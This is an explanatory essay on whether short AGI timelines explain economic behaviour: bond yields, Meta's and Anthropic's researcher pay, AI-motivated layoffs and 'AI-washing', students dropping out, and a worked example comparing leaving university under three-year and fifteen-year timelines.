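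People with more direct knowledge of AI seem to expect more from it. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that the five largest US technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of the study, this spending implies high expectations of economic growth, along with great uncertainty. That conflicts with the simplest reading of the bond studies. The companies may be better informed about AI than bond investors, or more prone to overestimate it. They may also be spending mainly to keep up with one another.

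The asset manager PIMCO agrees with the bond market's pricing and sees "no consistent evidence that rates have risen in response to AI developments". It relies partly on the same kind of event study. PIMCO also earns fees by managing bonds, which lose value when rates rise.

In January 2023, Chow and colleagues suggested that anyone who thought the market was wrong about AI could profit by betting that real interest rates would rise. That bet has probably paid off so far, since the ten-year real yield has risen by 1.3 percentage points. But if Andrews and Farboodi are right that new AI models have tended to push yields down, the profits may be due to government deficits and the Federal Reserve rather than AI.

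## How do short timelines affect hiring and career choices?

A student choosing a degree or a company training a recruit can't ignore AGI timelines as easily as a bond investor can, because the degree or training is worthwhile only if people still do that work several years later. Huge pay offers, hiring freezes and students leaving university can all look like signs that people expect AGI soon, but most have other plausible explanations.

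### What AI companies pay researchers

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs. In an internal memo, he named 11 recruits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Fortune (2025). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it felt as if someone were "breaking into our home", and OpenAI began revising its pay.

Most of the widely reported pay figures for AI researchers are unconfirmed. Altman said that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but his company was losing those staff, and Fortune (2025) notes that other reports disputed the bonuses. Fortune also cites a reported figure of more than $200 million for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's foundation model work. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) repeats a *New York Times* figure of $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke,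 a 24-year-old researcher. *Wired* reported packages of up to $300 million, but a Meta spokesman called such statements false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

The largest figure is for an offer that Andrew Tulloch refused. Meta's package could have reached $1.5 billion, but only with top bonuses and an excellent share price, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). He joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount, and in September 2026 he told colleagues that he was leaving. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that he had delayed leaving until Meta launched its new AI models and assistant, and that his reasons for leaving were unclear.

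Company accounts are more reliable, though they give only totals. Meta (2026) reported $13.7 billion of share-based pay for the first half of 2026, up 52 percent from a year earlier, while its headcount fell by 1 percent. Meta had already named AI talent as a reason for its rising pay costs. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kabir (2026). That is $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.3 million a year. This average could hide large differences between a few star researchers and everyone else.

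### Do short timelines explain the pay?

Zuckerberg has linked pay to timelines. In a 2025 interview with The Information, he said nobody knew when superintelligence would arrive, but that Meta should "bet and act as if it's going to be ready" within two to three years. Anyone who believed that, he added, would spend whatever it took to build the strongest team.

Meta could also justify such pay without AGI. Deitke's reported deal averages $62.5 million a year, while Meta plans to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026. A researcher who stopped Meta from wasting 0.05 percent of that would save it about $69 million. Timelines may still matter indirectly, because Zuckerberg has justified some of the data-centre spending by saying superintelligence might arrive early.

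Pay has also soared in China, where 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* attributes the rise to a shortage of talent. A headhunter estimates that only about 200 people in the country can lead the training of a very large model. One full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing, so companies pay for people who already know which data, methods and model sizes work. Much of this knowledge comes from unpublished failed experiments. Doctoral interns at the largest companies can now earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan (roughly $700 to $850) a day, up from an average of 10,000 yuan a month two years ago. More employers are also competing for talent, including Tencent and start-ups that have recently raised money, and none of these reasons for higher pay depends on a date for AGI.

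Short timelines alone don't explain the timing of Meta's hiring either. Meta made its famous offers in the summer of 2025, while the median AGI date forecast on Metaculus was slipping by years. According to Fortune (2025), Meta then froze hiring in its AI division while it reorganised, which would be odd if it expected AGI within two years. But Zuckerberg may not follow Metaculus, and he had already hired many of the people he wanted.

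Rising share prices explain some of the largest fortunes. An employee who received $1 million of Anthropic shares at the September 2025 valuation of $183 billion would have had about $8 million at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its listing, ignoring dilution. This gain came from investors raising the value of the shares, perhaps partly because they hoped for AGI, rather than from Anthropic deciding that any employee was worth $8 million. Staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026).

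### Employers that cut jobs before AI can do them

An employer can have a good reason to stop hiring before AI can do the job. Suppose it costs $40,000 to recruit and train someone who then brings in $15,000 a year more than their pay. The company recovers its money after two years and eight months, so a manager who expects AI to take over the job in two years has a financial reason to leave the post empty. Dismissing someone who is already trained makes less sense, because the company would lose $15,000 a year until the AI is ready.

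Many companies seem to have cut jobs or slowed hiring because of what they expect AI to do. For *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide in December 2025. According to theworkforward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39 percent had made low to moderate cuts in headcount "in anticipation of AI", 21 percent had made large ones, and another 29 percent were hiring fewer people. Only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they were already using, according to Cheapism, a consumer website. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* covers a later report by the same researchers, in which 90 percent of organisations had reduced or frozen hiring. This is probably the same result, since 39, 21 and 29 add up to 89.

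"In anticipation of AI" is a broad phrase. It could refer to AGI or to ordinary software released next year, and an executive can agree with it even if the company would have cut the jobs anyway. Other surveys are just as hard to interpret. Two-thirds of chief executives told the *Wall Street Journal* that they were freezing hiring because of uncertainty about both the economy and AI, so it is unknown how much of the freeze is due to AI. In a survey by the consultancy Mercer, 99 percent of chief executives expected AI and automation to cause "at least some" reduction in headcount within two years, according to Tom's Hardware, but that wording includes the loss of a single job.

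The number of jobs involved looks modest. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a working paper, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives. Intelligibberish's *CFOs Quietly Admit AI Layoffs Will Be 9x Higher This Year* (2026) reports that 44 percent planned AI-related job cuts in 2026, which would eliminate about 502,000 US jobs, or 0.4 percent of private-sector employment. That is about nine times the 55,000 layoffs attributed to AI in 2025. But employers blamed AI for only 12,304 announced cuts in January and February 2026, a pace of about 74,000 a year. Perhaps most of the planned cuts were still to come, or companies were making them quietly by not replacing people who left.

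The working paper found that AI had already raised productivity, most of all in finance and highly skilled services. If that is right, some of these job cuts are a response to what AI already does rather than to what companies expect from it. However, *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) cites a much less positive result.

### Is AI just an excuse?

Critics call many of these layoffs "AI-washing". Fortune's *'AI-washing' and 'forever layoffs'* uses the term, coined by the research firm Forrester, for two practices. Some companies blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons, and others lay people off too early because they expect AI to replace them. Forecasts about AI cause the second kind of layoff but only help companies justify the first.

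There is good evidence that the first practice is common. People Managing People reports that 59 percent of 1,000 American hiring managers surveyed by the website Resume.org said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to money problems. *The Great Turnover* (2026) reports that only 9 percent of managers in a Resume.org survey said AI had fully replaced certain roles, while 45 percent said it had partly reduced the need for new hires. That fits the hiring example above, where leaving a post empty makes more sense than dismissing someone.

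Job cuts are also too widespread for AI to explain them all. S&P Global found that 83 percent of the companies in an index of 1,200 large firms had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, and 80 percent reported workforce reductions. Many made these cuts whether or not they had adopted AI, according to Angelo (2026), and the cuts were not linked to higher returns.

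Companies often have several motives for cutting jobs. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026, and it had two possible motives that don't require a belief in AGI. Its finance chief had said in January that output per engineer was up 30 percent since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). Meta may therefore have been responding to productivity gains that AI had already produced. Data-centre spending had also reduced its quarterly free cash flow (the cash left after investment) from $8.5 billion to $0.8 billion in a year, which would make many companies look for savings.

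### Students and founders

A few students have left university because they expected AGI soon. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* reports that Alice Blair dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she was "concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". She went to work in AI safety. Briefly's article of the same title also quotes the economic argument that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at university is "one year subtracted from your short career". This argument depends on employers adopting AI quickly, not on AI killing people.

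No survey seems to have counted how many students have left for such reasons. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that half of 326 students worried about AI's effect on their job prospects. In a later poll by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, reported in Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026), 14 percent of US college students had thought "a great deal" about changing their major or field of study because of AI, and another 33 percent "a fair amount". Students who think about changing their major may have no plans to drop out, and their worries may be about ordinary office software rather than AGI.

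Founders' motives are even harder to identify, because investors are offering so much money for AI start-ups that a student might leave to found one without any view on timelines. The clearest documented case of a founder acting on a forecast is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who published his and then started a fund to bet on it. Most departures are less well explained. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 to found an AI company with three colleagues, and 凤凰网 gives no reason. Expecting powerful AI can evidently also make people leave the industry, as 凤凰网 mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September for fear that AI companies were racing to build something they might not be able to control.

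### The "last chance" to build wealth

Some people in San Francisco's AI industry say that the next few years are the last chance to get rich. They argue that wages will collapse once AI can do all the work, and that anyone who doesn't already own shares or property will never catch up. They joke, sometimes half-seriously, about escaping the "permanent underclass".

This is true only if timelines are short and AI also pushes wages down, which it may not do even if it can do the work. If chips and electricity stay scarce, companies may save AI for the most valuable tasks and keep paying people to do the rest. Physical jobs could also last longer than office jobs if robots lag behind.

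The argument for building up savings before AGI also assumes that owners will keep most of the gains. If a government taxed AI companies heavily and shared out the money, having no savings would matter much less. Higher returns could also make it easier to live on modest savings. Someone who wants $60,000 a year from investments needs $1.5 million at a 4 percent return after inflation, but only $600,000 at 10 percent. The rapid growth that might follow AGI could bring such returns, unless most of them go to founders and early investors.

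Savings are also worth little if AI kills everyone or makes everyone rich, so the "last chance" argument works only if AI destroys wages but leaves money valuable and property rights intact. That could happen, but even someone who is sure AGI will arrive in 2029 can reasonably doubt that outcome.

Founding a company may be a poor way to get rich before AGI arrives. Many start-ups take more than three years to find a buyer, and AI could make their products worthless first. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, points out that shares in today's leading AI companies are worth most if timelines are short. Longer timelines leave more time for an AI winter or for other companies to overtake them.

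### One decision under two timelines

Suppose a student has two years of university left. They could leave now for a job paying $80,000 a year, or stay, pay $30,000 a year in fees, and then take a job paying $110,000 a year. To favour dropping out as much as possible, assume that AI ends all paid work on a certain date, and ignore inflation, interest and pay rises.

If that date is three years away, a student who leaves earns $240,000, while one who stays nets only $50,000 after paying $60,000 in fees and working for a single year. If it is fifteen years away, the student nets $1.2 million by leaving and $1.37 million by staying. Staying yields more money if paid work lasts more than about nine years and four months.

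Suppose the student thinks these are the only two possibilities. Leaving gains $190,000 if the three-year timeline is right and loses $170,000 if it is wrong, so it makes sense only if the chance of the three-year timeline is above 47 percent. A student who puts that chance at 20 percent should stay, even though they take AGI very seriously.

Many universities let students take a year off, which makes the decision less risky. If the student works for a year and then returns, the fifteen-year total is $1.34 million, only $30,000 less than staying throughout. If the three-year timeline turns out to be right, they can keep the job and earn the full $240,000. This works only if a year is long enough to tell which timeline is right, which is doubtful because the Metaculus median moved years later in 2025 and then back again in 2026. If the student returned to university after a year and the three-year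 timeline then came true, they would end up with only $20,000.

The table applies the same comparison to other choices.

| Choice | AI takes over in three years | AI takes over in fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| Start a five-year doctorate | Work ends before the student finishes | Ten years to use it |
| Put most savings into leading AI companies | Could pay very well if they stay ahead | More time for a crash or for rivals to overtake them |
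| Move into AI safety | Best for people who can do useful work now | Time to train first |
| Learn to use current AI tools well | Useful immediately | Useful immediately, though the tools will change |
| Keep enough savings for a year without work | Useful unless money stops mattering | Useful |

The first three choices depend on the date, while the last two make sense under either timeline. Some choices can still be useful if the forecast is wrong. Forethought argues that AI safety research aimed at short timelines also builds a community of researchers, who could move on to other problems if AGI takes longer. A student who leaves university for a safety job may therefore have useful experience in fifteen years, but would still lack a degree.
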